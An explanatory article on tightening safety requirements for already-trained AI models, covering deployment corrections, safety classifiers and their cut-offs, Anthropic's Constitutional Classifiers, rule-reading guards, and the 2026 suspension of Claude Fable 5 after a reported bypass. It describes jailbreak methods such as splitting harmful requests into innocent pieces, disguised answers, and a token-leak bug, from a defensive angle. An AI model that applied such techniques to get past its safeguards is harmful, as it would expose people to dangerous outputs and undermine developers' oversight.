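# Applying stricter safety requirements to AI systems that are already trained

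## What does it mean to tighten a safety requirement after training?

A safety requirement for an AI system is a stated limit on the harm the system may cause. Legislators, regulators and the companies that build the systems can all set such limits. They can also make a limit stricter after a system has been trained and put into use, so that the system is subject to a requirement its developers did not train it to meet. A retrofit is a change to the trained system that makes it meet the new requirement. Lawmakers can also grandfather existing products, which means exempting them from the new requirement temporarily or permanently. The EU's AI Act does this for some systems.

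### How training fixes the weights

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of small calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights, and they largely determine what the model does with a given input. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run an enormous collection of text, images or audio through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. A language model, for instance, repeatedly has to predict the next word of a passage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

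Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, which might include good answers to medical questions and refusals to explain how to build a bomb. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or an action, a human rater or an automatic check scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For a system that acts, such as a robot, this training produces a policy, which maps situations to actions. A chatbot learns many of its refusals in these later stages, so they reflect the developer's safety rules at the time of training.

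After training, the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute every answer, stay fixed while people use it. Neither a user's correction in a conversation nor a new law changes them. Developers can update the model by fine-tuning it again, which costs far less than repeating pretraining, but someone has to decide to do it and then test the result. The product people use also includes filters, standing instructions, tools and account controls, all of which a developer can change without changing the weights.

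### Three ways a requirement tightens

A safety requirement specifies what counts as harm, how often it may happen, and which uses the limit covers. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), which governed the chatbot Grok, specified all three. The harm was substantial help with biological or chemical weapons, which xAI broke down into five critical steps such as planning and obtaining materials. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on a test that xAI built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. That rate is the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable risk. The limit applied to deployed systems, though xAI reserved the right to answer vetted users such as safety auditors.

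The limit in xAI's earlier rules is a share of restricted test queries, and it doesn't directly measure the share of all conversations that end in harm. Using harder test queries would therefore make the requirement stricter without changing the number. xAI's later *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) gives no figure in its criteria for accepting risk, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether the limit has moved.

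The simplest way to tighten a requirement is to lower how often a model may break it. Suppose, as an invented example, that xAI had lowered its threshold for answering restricted queries from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200. A model that answers 1 in 25 would have passed before the change and failed after it. A filter that stopped more than seven in eight of those answers would bring the model below the new threshold. The developer at least knows what to look for and already has a test for it.

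When the definition of harm widens, there may not yet be a test for what was added. OpenAI's standard safety tests for ChatGPT had long covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide. The addition formally applied to future releases, but OpenAI also wrote new test sets and compared two versions of a model already in service, from 15 August and 3 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the October update cut responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65 to 80%. This reduction is relative, so if 10% of answers had fallen short before, 2 to 3.5% still would afterwards, and judging whether that is good enough would require a threshold. Extending a requirement to more uses has much the same effect.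 If xAI dropped its exception for vetted users, for example, answers that had been permissible would start to count as failures.

Sometimes the limit stays the same, but new evidence shows that the system exceeds it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after launch because of its toxic output. Microsoft's standard for such output had presumably not changed, but users had shown that Tay violated it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives two reasons to expect such surprises. Tests before release miss problems, partly because real use involves other software and hostile users that no test includes. People also find ways to get more out of a finished model, by connecting it to tools or prompting it better, so the risk from a model can grow while its weights stay the same. One such discovery is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.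 xAI now lists a serious incident as a possible trigger for a new evaluation, along with any reason to believe that its grounds for accepting a risk have changed.

### Where a fix can go

O'Brien and colleagues wrote their paper in September 2023, when there was little public work on what a developer should do once a released model turned out to be dangerous. They borrowed from the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents, and sorted the possible "deployment corrections" into five groups:

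- restrictions on particular users
- caps on how often people can use the model
- restrictions on its capabilities or features
- restrictions on what people may use it for
- shutdown

The many options were meant to give developers choices between doing nothing and switching the model off. For example, a company could limit how many prompts the general public can send per hour while exempting emergency services that depend on the model.

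*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, groups safety measures into five families by how they work. Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model or removes it. Behavioural alignment trains the model to refuse. Detection and intervention catches harmful requests and answers as they occur. Access control governs who can use the model and what the model itself can reach. Supporting ecosystem measures strengthen defences elsewhere, for instance by improving the screening of DNA orders. Although the Forum was describing its own members' practice, it acknowledged that methods for removing knowledge after training remain uncertain. It reported that developers rely more heavily on measures they apply after deployment, which they can implement and assess more reliably.

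Together, the two lists cover seven places to intervene. The outermost is access. The company that hosts a model can block accounts, require proof of identity or cap usage, probably within hours, since nothing needs training. But these restrictions stop harmless requests as well as harmful ones from the people they shut out.

A safety classifier is a smaller model that reads requests or answers and flags those that break a rule. The operator of the main model can add one in days if an existing language model only needs a new instruction, or in weeks if the classifier needs training. Anthropic had a new one in service 19 days after a US order of June 2026 led it to suspend its model Claude Fable 5. A classifier can block a harmless case, which is a false positive, or let a harmful one through, which is a false negative. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes deliberately accepting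 more false positives by setting classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This safety margin makes the classifiers more likely to catch harmful requests. To soften the effect on users, a developer can use a fallback, which sends blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them.

The third place to apply a stricter requirement is the model's outputs. A classifier can check an answer while the model is still writing it, which helps when an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful reply. Ordinary software can also do some of this checking, such as scanning generated code for known security flaws. The same people can make this change at about the same speed.

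For systems that act in the world, operators can also add restrictions that apply after the system chooses an action but before it carries it out. An operator can confine a software agent to a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and networks, or require human approval before it runs code. A runtime shield goes further by checking each action before the system carries it out and replacing unsafe ones. The operator of an agent or robot can change permissions within a day or so, but a shield takes longer because somebody first has to specify which actions are unsafe.

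Unlike the fixes described so far, changing the weights can alter the model's abilities. Developers can use ordinary fine-tuning, constrained fine-tuning, which improves one measure while holding another within a set limit, or unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or an ability. For a model that the developer keeps on its own servers, only the developer or someone it authorises can do this, and it takes weeks or months; the two ChatGPT versions that OpenAI compared were seven weeks apart. The change may not be permanent. The Frontier Model Forum notes that fine-tuning a model on a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo its safety training, and that modest retraining can restore "unlearned" abilities.

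Going back to the training data is slower still. The developer removes hazardous material from it and trains a new model, which takes months and, for a leading system, could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting protection is more durable. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the data was ten times as effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. But filtering can remove useful knowledge, since the biology that helps someone modify a pathogen also helps someone else design a vaccine. And a model may piece together a dangerous ability from harmless sources that no filter would have caught.

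The last resort is to withdraw the model. Its host can do this in hours or days, as Microsoft did with Tay and as Meta did with its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been around long enough for many other products to depend on it. They worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model once hospitals or power companies had built it into their work. That seems right, because those customers would need a replacement, however quickly the model could be shut down.

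Most of this assumes that the developer still controls the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot change those copies. It can publish a corrected version, but users need not install it, and some will remove the safeguards from the version they have. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual misuse but doesn't affect copies already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues left open-weight models out of their toolkit for this reason. A firm that runs an open-weight model in its own product can still add filters, so a regulator may find it easier to impose requirements on that firm than to control the weights.

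### Cost, reliability and loss of ability

Three measures can be used to compare fixes as different as a blocked account and a new training run. The simplest is the money, computing power and staff time that the change takes, plus the delay before it enters service. Some fixes also use resources once they are in service. A classifier that checks every request uses computing power and makes the user wait a little longer each time, so a fix that is cheap to introduce can become expensive to run on a popular service.

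Reliability depends on how much harm still gets through. For a classifier, testers measure recall, the share of harmful cases that it catches. For a whole system, they count harmful answers on a fixed set of test requests and hire red teams, people who attack the system to find its weaknesses. These two tests can give very different results because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is nearly 10%. A reliability figure means little without the number of attempts and some account of how hard the testers tried.

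Loss of ability takes two forms. First, the system may start refusing harmless work, which testers measure as the share of harmless requests it blocks. This is easy to confuse with precision, the share of blocked requests that were harmful. If 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, a classifier that blocks 99% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest will block 99 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones. Its precision is only 9%, even though it allows 99% of harmless requests. The second form is the safety tax, the loss of general ability caused by safety training. Researchers measure it by comparing the model's scores on the same tests, such as mathematics or coding, before and after the training.

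## How does a filter around a finished model enforce a stricter limit?

A company that has to allow less harm than before can tighten the filter around its model without changing the weights. Anthropic has described one such filter in detail, Constitutional Classifiers, which it built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version dates from early 2025 and the second from January 2026.

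### From written rules to a trained classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of rules in ordinary language, called a constitution. The rules describe both forbidden content, such as advice on acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as the properties of household chemicals. Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

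The permitted list for the chemical weapons classifier also contains phishing, counterfeiting and other crimes unrelated to chemistry. They are harmful, but this classifier only has to detect content about chemical weapons, and other safeguards have to deal with the rest. When Sharma and colleagues added training examples based on the permitted list, the classifiers' robustness to jailbreaks improved by more than 40%.

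Next, a language model turns the rules into examples by writing requests that cover every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. For this, Sharma and colleagues used a version of Claude without the training that makes it refuse. Another model discards any refusals it still produces. Software then makes more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also added harmless conversations from contractors to reduce false positives. With this method, nobody has to collect and label thousands of real conversations about nerve agents. If a regulator added a group of chemicals to the definition of harm, Anthropic could add it to the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

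The classifiers are language models that Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned on these examples. For the improved 2025 system, they started from a copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, that had only been pretrained. Copies with safety training did worse, probably because that training had already given them a different definition of harm. For instance, such a model may treat all talk of explosives as dangerous when the rules cover only chemical weapons.

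One classifier reads the request. Another reads the answer as Claude writes it and, after each token (a word or a piece of a word), estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate gets too high, the system stops the answer, and the user keeps only what has already appeared. To find out whether this happens early enough, Sharma and colleagues looked at 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. In 117 of them, the system stopped the answer only after harmful information had appeared.

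### Choosing the cut-off

A classifier of this kind scores each exchange, and the developer chooses a cut-off above which the system blocks it. Harmful exchanges tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. A graduate student's chemistry question can score higher than a well-disguised request for a weapon. Lowering the cut-off reduces false negatives by catching more of the disguised requests, but it also blocks more questions like the student's. Anthropic later made this trade-off deliberately when it gave the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 a safety margin.

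The size of the trade depends on four numbers. Suppose a service handles N exchanges a day, of which H are harmful, and the filter catches a share r of the harmful ones and blocks a share f of the rest. Then:

- harmful exchanges missed = H × (1 − r)
- harmless exchanges blocked = (N − H) × f

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones, so each day it misses 10 harmful exchanges and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. A new requirement then allows only one miss a day, so the filter has to catch 99%. If the developer can only achieve this with a cut-off that blocks 0.5% of harmless exchanges, the filter will block about 50,000 of them a day.

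The last few harmful exchanges are by far the hardest to catch without blocking harmless ones. Under the old cut-off, the service blocked about 56 harmless exchanges for each harmful one it caught. The stricter cut-off catches nine more harmful exchanges but blocks 45,000 more harmless ones, or 5,000 for each additional catch. The tenfold rise in false positives is an assumption, and a real filter could do better or worse depending on how much the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges overlap.

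Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of cut-offs for their two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false positives. The filter could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on real multi-turn conversations, and at most 5 points on a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. On real single-turn requests, the false-positive rate itself could be at most 5%.

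This gives the best protection available for a given amount of inconvenience, but it may not satisfy a law. A developer who has to meet a stated limit on harm would instead need to set the allowed number of misses first, then measure how many harmless requests the filter blocks. Showing that a filter catches 99% of harmful requests would also take many more harmful test cases than showing that it catches 90%.

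Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype of a very strict filter. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product.

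Instead of moving the cut-off, developers can improve the classifier so that it catches more harmful content at the same false-positive rate. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers, more training data and more varied rewriting of the examples all helped. These improvements take longer than moving the cut-off, and larger classifiers cost more to run.

### How well the 2025 system worked

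For the improved system, the team trained new classifiers on rules that covered only chemical weapons. In a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%.

The classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. Most of the increase came from processing input, since the average request, including attached text, was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer only about 600. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic noted that this rise was not statistically significant. A rise of that size would still matter on a large service, since a false-positive rate of 0.38% would block about 38,000 harmless exchanges a day in the invented example.

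That average also doesn't show which users are refused most. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. In a sample of real users' chemistry conversations, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Tightening a filter against chemical weapons therefore mostly inconveniences chemists and barely changes the refusal rate for all traffic. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones were not good enough at chemistry.

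The scope of the rules probably also affects the false-positive rate. With the same improved methods but broader rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. The two systems differed in other ways, so this is not a clean comparison, but it is what we would expect if a wider definition of harm brings in more borderline cases.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of the system online for a week and challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The system withstood the attempts for five days, but by the end of the challenge four participants had answers to all eight questions, one of them through a universal jailbreak. The challenge was easier than a real attack in some respects, because an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers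 unchanged all week. In normal service, it could have updated them as it learned of new attacks.

Software bugs can also make a filter fail. During the prototype's trial, one report seemed to show a universal jailbreak, but the team traced it to a bug in the surrounding software that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. A developer that adds a filter to a finished model has to test the whole product, including the parts that act on the classifier's decision.

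### The January 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a weakness in the first design, which judged the request and the answer separately. Attackers could break a harmful request into pieces that looked innocent, or get Claude to disguise its answer so that it made no sense without the request. These tricks made Claude less capable, lowering its score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. The difference between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces Claude's performance even less.

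The team's first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It first checks the request alone, then keeps checking as the answer grows. Attackers found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the filter needed 50% more computing power than the older design because a larger model had to read the answers.

To reduce the computation required, the team used a small classifier to screen every exchange and send anything suspicious to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. About 10% of traffic went to the larger classifier. A flag from the small classifier no longer means a refusal, so its threshold can be very low without annoying users. It has to be low because the larger classifier never checks exchanges that the small one doesn't flag. If the small classifier caught 99% of harmful exchanges and the larger one caught 95%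 of those, the pair would catch about 94%. This system used less than a fifth as much computation as the exchange classifier alone, although part of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reads the main model's own internal calculations. As Claude processes each token, it produces a long list of intermediate numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a number that it learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

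p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, w is the matching list of learned numbers, and b is a learned constant. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the way they train the probe. They average the raw score, w · a + b, over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word cannot block an answer. They also make the probe's errors count for more at the tokens where its averaged score is highest. The weight on the error at token t is

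exp(z_t / τ) ÷ the sum of exp(z_s / τ) over all the tokens s

where z is the averaged score and τ sets how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. They need this because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless sentences and only one of them turn dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% for the shared beginning. With the weighting, a low score there costs almost nothing. A high score in a harmless conversation costs a great deal, which is appropriate because a single high score can end an answer.

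A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the main model has already calculated. For a model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. Their probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 on roughly 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

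The probe and the external classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so the final system combines them. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the classifier. For those exchanges, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's raw score to 0.45 times the classifier's and compares the total with the cut-off. Only the operator of the main model can install a probe, because nobody else has access to its activations. A firm that rents the model over the internet would have to add an external classifier instead.

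The table gives the results for all four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The compute figures are relative to Anthropic's rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per thousand attempts | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
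|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1% to the computation needed for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, which Anthropic compares with 0.38% for the 2025 system. Some of that improvement came before the new design, since the rebuilt version of the old system refused only 0.073%. The final version also refuses slightly more requests than the cascade without a probe.

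The large fall in cost is more certain than the fall in vulnerabilities, because the last design's vulnerability rate is based on a single discovery. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but would turn up one or none by chance about 12% of the time. For the last two designs, Anthropic also replaced half of the test questions, gave attackers sample questions with marking guides, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Those attackers were probably better prepared, so the true improvement could be larger than the rates suggest.

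Who attacks a filter matters as much as how often they try. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with considerable effort and automated tools. None of the paid attackers had found one in 569,000 attempts. No one in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with the probe either, but the experience with the cascade makes that only moderately reassuring. A reward programme alone could not show that a filter meets a requirement that no universal jailbreak exist.

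### Guards that read the rule

Even with synthetic examples, the developer must train the filter again and choose a new cut-off for each new rule. Another kind of filter, which I will call a rule-reading guard because it has no standard name, takes the written rule as part of its input each time it judges a message, so the developer can change the rule by editing the text.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an open-weight guard of this kind in two sizes. The guard receives a rule and a piece of content, reasons about them in writing and then gives a verdict. A conventional classifier instead has to infer the rule from examples that people have labelled under it. OpenAI uses a similar internal system called Safety Reasoner, whose rules it can change faster than it could retrain a classifier. When the company releases a new model, it often starts with stricter rules and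 adjusts them as it learns what the risks are. Developers can also train a main model to accept adjustable rules itself.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends writing the guard's rules in 400 to 600 tokens, with definitions, criteria, and examples of text that breaks the rules and text that doesn't. The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and warns that accuracy drops a little with each additional set of rules. Statutes tend to be longer and vaguer, so someone would first have to turn a new law into a short, concrete rule. The guard would then enforce that person's reading of the law.

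OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes an internal test in which each case involved several sets of rules, and the guard had to be right about all of them. The larger guard got 46.3% of cases right, the smaller one 43.6%, and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. A guard that was right 90% of the time on each of seven rules, with independent errors, would score only 48% on such a test. On a public moderation test with one verdict per item, both sizes had an F1 score of 82.9%. F1 combines recall and precision, and 100% is perfect.

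OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Sharma and colleagues found something similar when they compared their trained classifiers with a larger Claude model that received a written description of the task. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less.

*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the opposite. The researchers, who work at the bank Capital One, ran a range of guards on the same hardware, using five public test sets and one of their own. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are classifiers with fixed rules learned in training, while the other guards in the table read the rules when they run.

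| Guard | Average F1 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.6% | 0.8 seconds |
| WildGuard | 78.7% | 1.4 seconds |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low reasoning | 90.5% | 8.1 seconds |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium reasoning | 90.0% | 22.1 seconds |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high reasoning | 82.0% | 63.0 seconds |
| Gemma 4 26B, a general-purpose model | 90.3% | 3.9 seconds |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on hard cases only | 90.3% | 7.5 seconds |

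I think the two findings are compatible. OpenAI and Anthropic compared guards that read the rules with classifiers trained for the task being tested. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, however, were trained on general categories of harm and then tested on datasets that often define harm differently. A finished product has much the same problem after a requirement changes, because its classifier was trained on the old rule. Until someone retrains it, a guard that can read the new rule may well be more accurate.

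A delay of eight seconds per check is far too long for most chat services, and more reasoning made gpt-oss-safeguard slower without making it more accurate. Safety reasoning also uses a lot of computing power, up to 16% of the total in some recent launches, OpenAI reports. That figure covers many kinds of harm, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1% for Anthropic's weapons filter, but the difference is large enough to show why companies avoid running such a guard on everything. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content and sends only that to Safety Reasoner. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background while the user carries on, and intervenes only if it detects a problem.

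Other designs use even more computation on each decision. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a process modelled on a court trial. Software searches a collection of rule documents for the passages most relevant to an answer. One language model argues that the answer breaks those rules and another defends it. After two rounds, a third model scores the answer from one to three for breaking the rules and from one to three for practical danger. A total of five or six means unsafe, four is borderline, and anything lower is safe.

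Averaged over eight test sets, CourtGuard was right 87% of the time, WildGuard 86%, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b 82% and Llama Guard 4 77%. The test sets had only 50 to 450 items each, so the one-point lead over WildGuard means little. WildGuard, however, cannot apply an unfamiliar rule. Given Wikipedia's rules on vandalism in place of its safety documents, CourtGuard judged 90 of 100 edits correctly without retraining. But gpt-oss-safeguard-20b also got 90, and the ordinary model underlying CourtGuard got 86, so the trial format added little here.

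Suleymanov and colleagues also tested CourtGuard on 33 difficult cases under European privacy and copyright law, and a legal expert agreed with it in 31 of them (93.9%). The expert reviewed CourtGuard's reasoning and verdict rather than deciding each case independently, which makes agreement more likely. Two rounds of debate and a judgment take at least five calls to a language model, and they accept that this makes the system slower.

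### Does the guard follow the rule it reads?

A guard can give the correct verdict without applying the rules it was given, because it may flag any message it already classifies as harmful. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested this by taking messages that broke one rule on a list, deleting that rule and asking for a new verdict. A guard that relied on the list should have changed its answer to safe. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to enforce custom rules, did so in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. Putting the same rules in a different order also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy, from about 82% to 74%.

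Deleting a rule loosens the requirement, so this doesn't directly test tightening. But a guard that fails to respond to a deletion may also fail to respond to an addition, especially if the new rule forbids something the guard learned to classify as harmless. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) studies similar failures with images by changing the rule while keeping the picture the same. One existing image guard scored 62.5 on families of rules that appear in the benchmark's training data and 39.5 on definitions held out from it. A developer who adds a rule should therefore test the guard on pairs of cases where only the rule differs, since a good overall score is little evidence that the guard responds to the change.

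Researchers are also making these guards faster. Li and colleagues trained a guard to do most of its reasoning in internal calculations instead of written text. It took about 0.75 seconds per case, compared with 8.4 seconds for a small model that reasons in writing, and was more accurate, but it still got more than a quarter of the cases wrong on a test with shuffled and deleted rules. *Jev-Guard* (2026) covers the actions of software agents and stores its rules in a tree that operators can edit. A full review takes about 240 milliseconds, and its safety verdicts were right in 93.7% of about 7,000 cases. But its accuracy varied a lot by task, and it was right only half the time when judging pairs of software functions for security flaws.

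Most rule-reading guards return a verdict instead of a score, so a developer who wants to allow fewer violations of the same rule cannot easily do so by lowering a cut-off. CourtGuard's points allow a crude adjustment, since an operator could start blocking borderline answers as well. A trained classifier allows much finer adjustment but needs new training when the definition of harm changes. A developer facing a new definition could start by using a rule-reading guard on suspicious traffic, have people check its verdicts, and use the corrected cases to train a faster classifier with its own cut-off.

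## What happened when the US government demanded a fix to Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it three days later under a US government order, and brought it back on 1 July with a new safety classifier. Most of the technical detail about this fix comes from Anthropic, and most of the government's account comes from unnamed officials.

### Three days on the market

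In April, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos and said it could not offer the model to the public because hackers might use it to break into computer networks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026), the warning caused panic among executives and government officials. Fable 5 let Anthropic sell a model of this class to everyone. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on the same day to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The two differ in their safeguards, so anyone who got past all of Fable's would in effect have Mythos.

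Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of testing before the launch. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams all attacked the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic said at launch that people would probably find narrower jailbreaks. It also began keeping customer data for 30 days so it could study successful attacks.

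Amazon's researchers found a bypass within days. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes what followed, largely from unnamed sources. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share a report on the bypass. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, and users lost access by about 10 pm.

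The Commerce Department issued the order using export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from going abroad. As Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), the order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls based on nationality.

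### Had the safeguards failed?

The officials' case rested on how capable the underlying model was. One administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. On this view, a bypass that would be a minor problem in a weaker model is alarming in Fable, because only its safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's abilities. A person familiar with the government's thinking also criticized Anthropic's response, describing a "lack of seriousness". This person said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

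Anthropic replied that the bypass had given nobody a new ability. The Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. The company also warned that government recalls over findings this narrow would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer could prevent every jailbreak.

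Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report contained. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic gave her the report, but she is the only outside expert quoted in these accounts who is known to have read it.

The published evidence favours Anthropic on how much harm this bypass could do. It is less informative about the officials' broader worry, which was presumably that people who could get past the safeguards in one place within days might soon get past them somewhere more important. The most relevant evidence comes from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the government. CAISI tested both the old safeguards, which had led to the shutdown, and the new ones. According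 to Anthropic, its researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic's announcement includes none of their results.

Some observers doubted that the order was only about safety. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to bar their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its product "as a munition in every press release".

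In an essay written shortly before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI models to aircraft and argued that regulators should have the power to block or reverse a release that falls short of high safety standards. The company objected to the process. It said that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic understood which bypass had worried the officials and later worked with them on the fix, but in its published accounts it mentions no threshold that the fix had to meet.

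### The new classifier

Fable 5 already had a wider safety margin than any earlier Anthropic model, which left room for small failures before an attacker reached anything dangerous. Anthropic says the Amazon technique got Fable to do a routine defensive task that fell inside this margin, meaning the classifiers were supposed to block it only as a precaution. The company distinguishes this from a narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and from a universal jailbreak.

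Anthropic nevertheless worked closely with the government to train a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. It stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. In the rest, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

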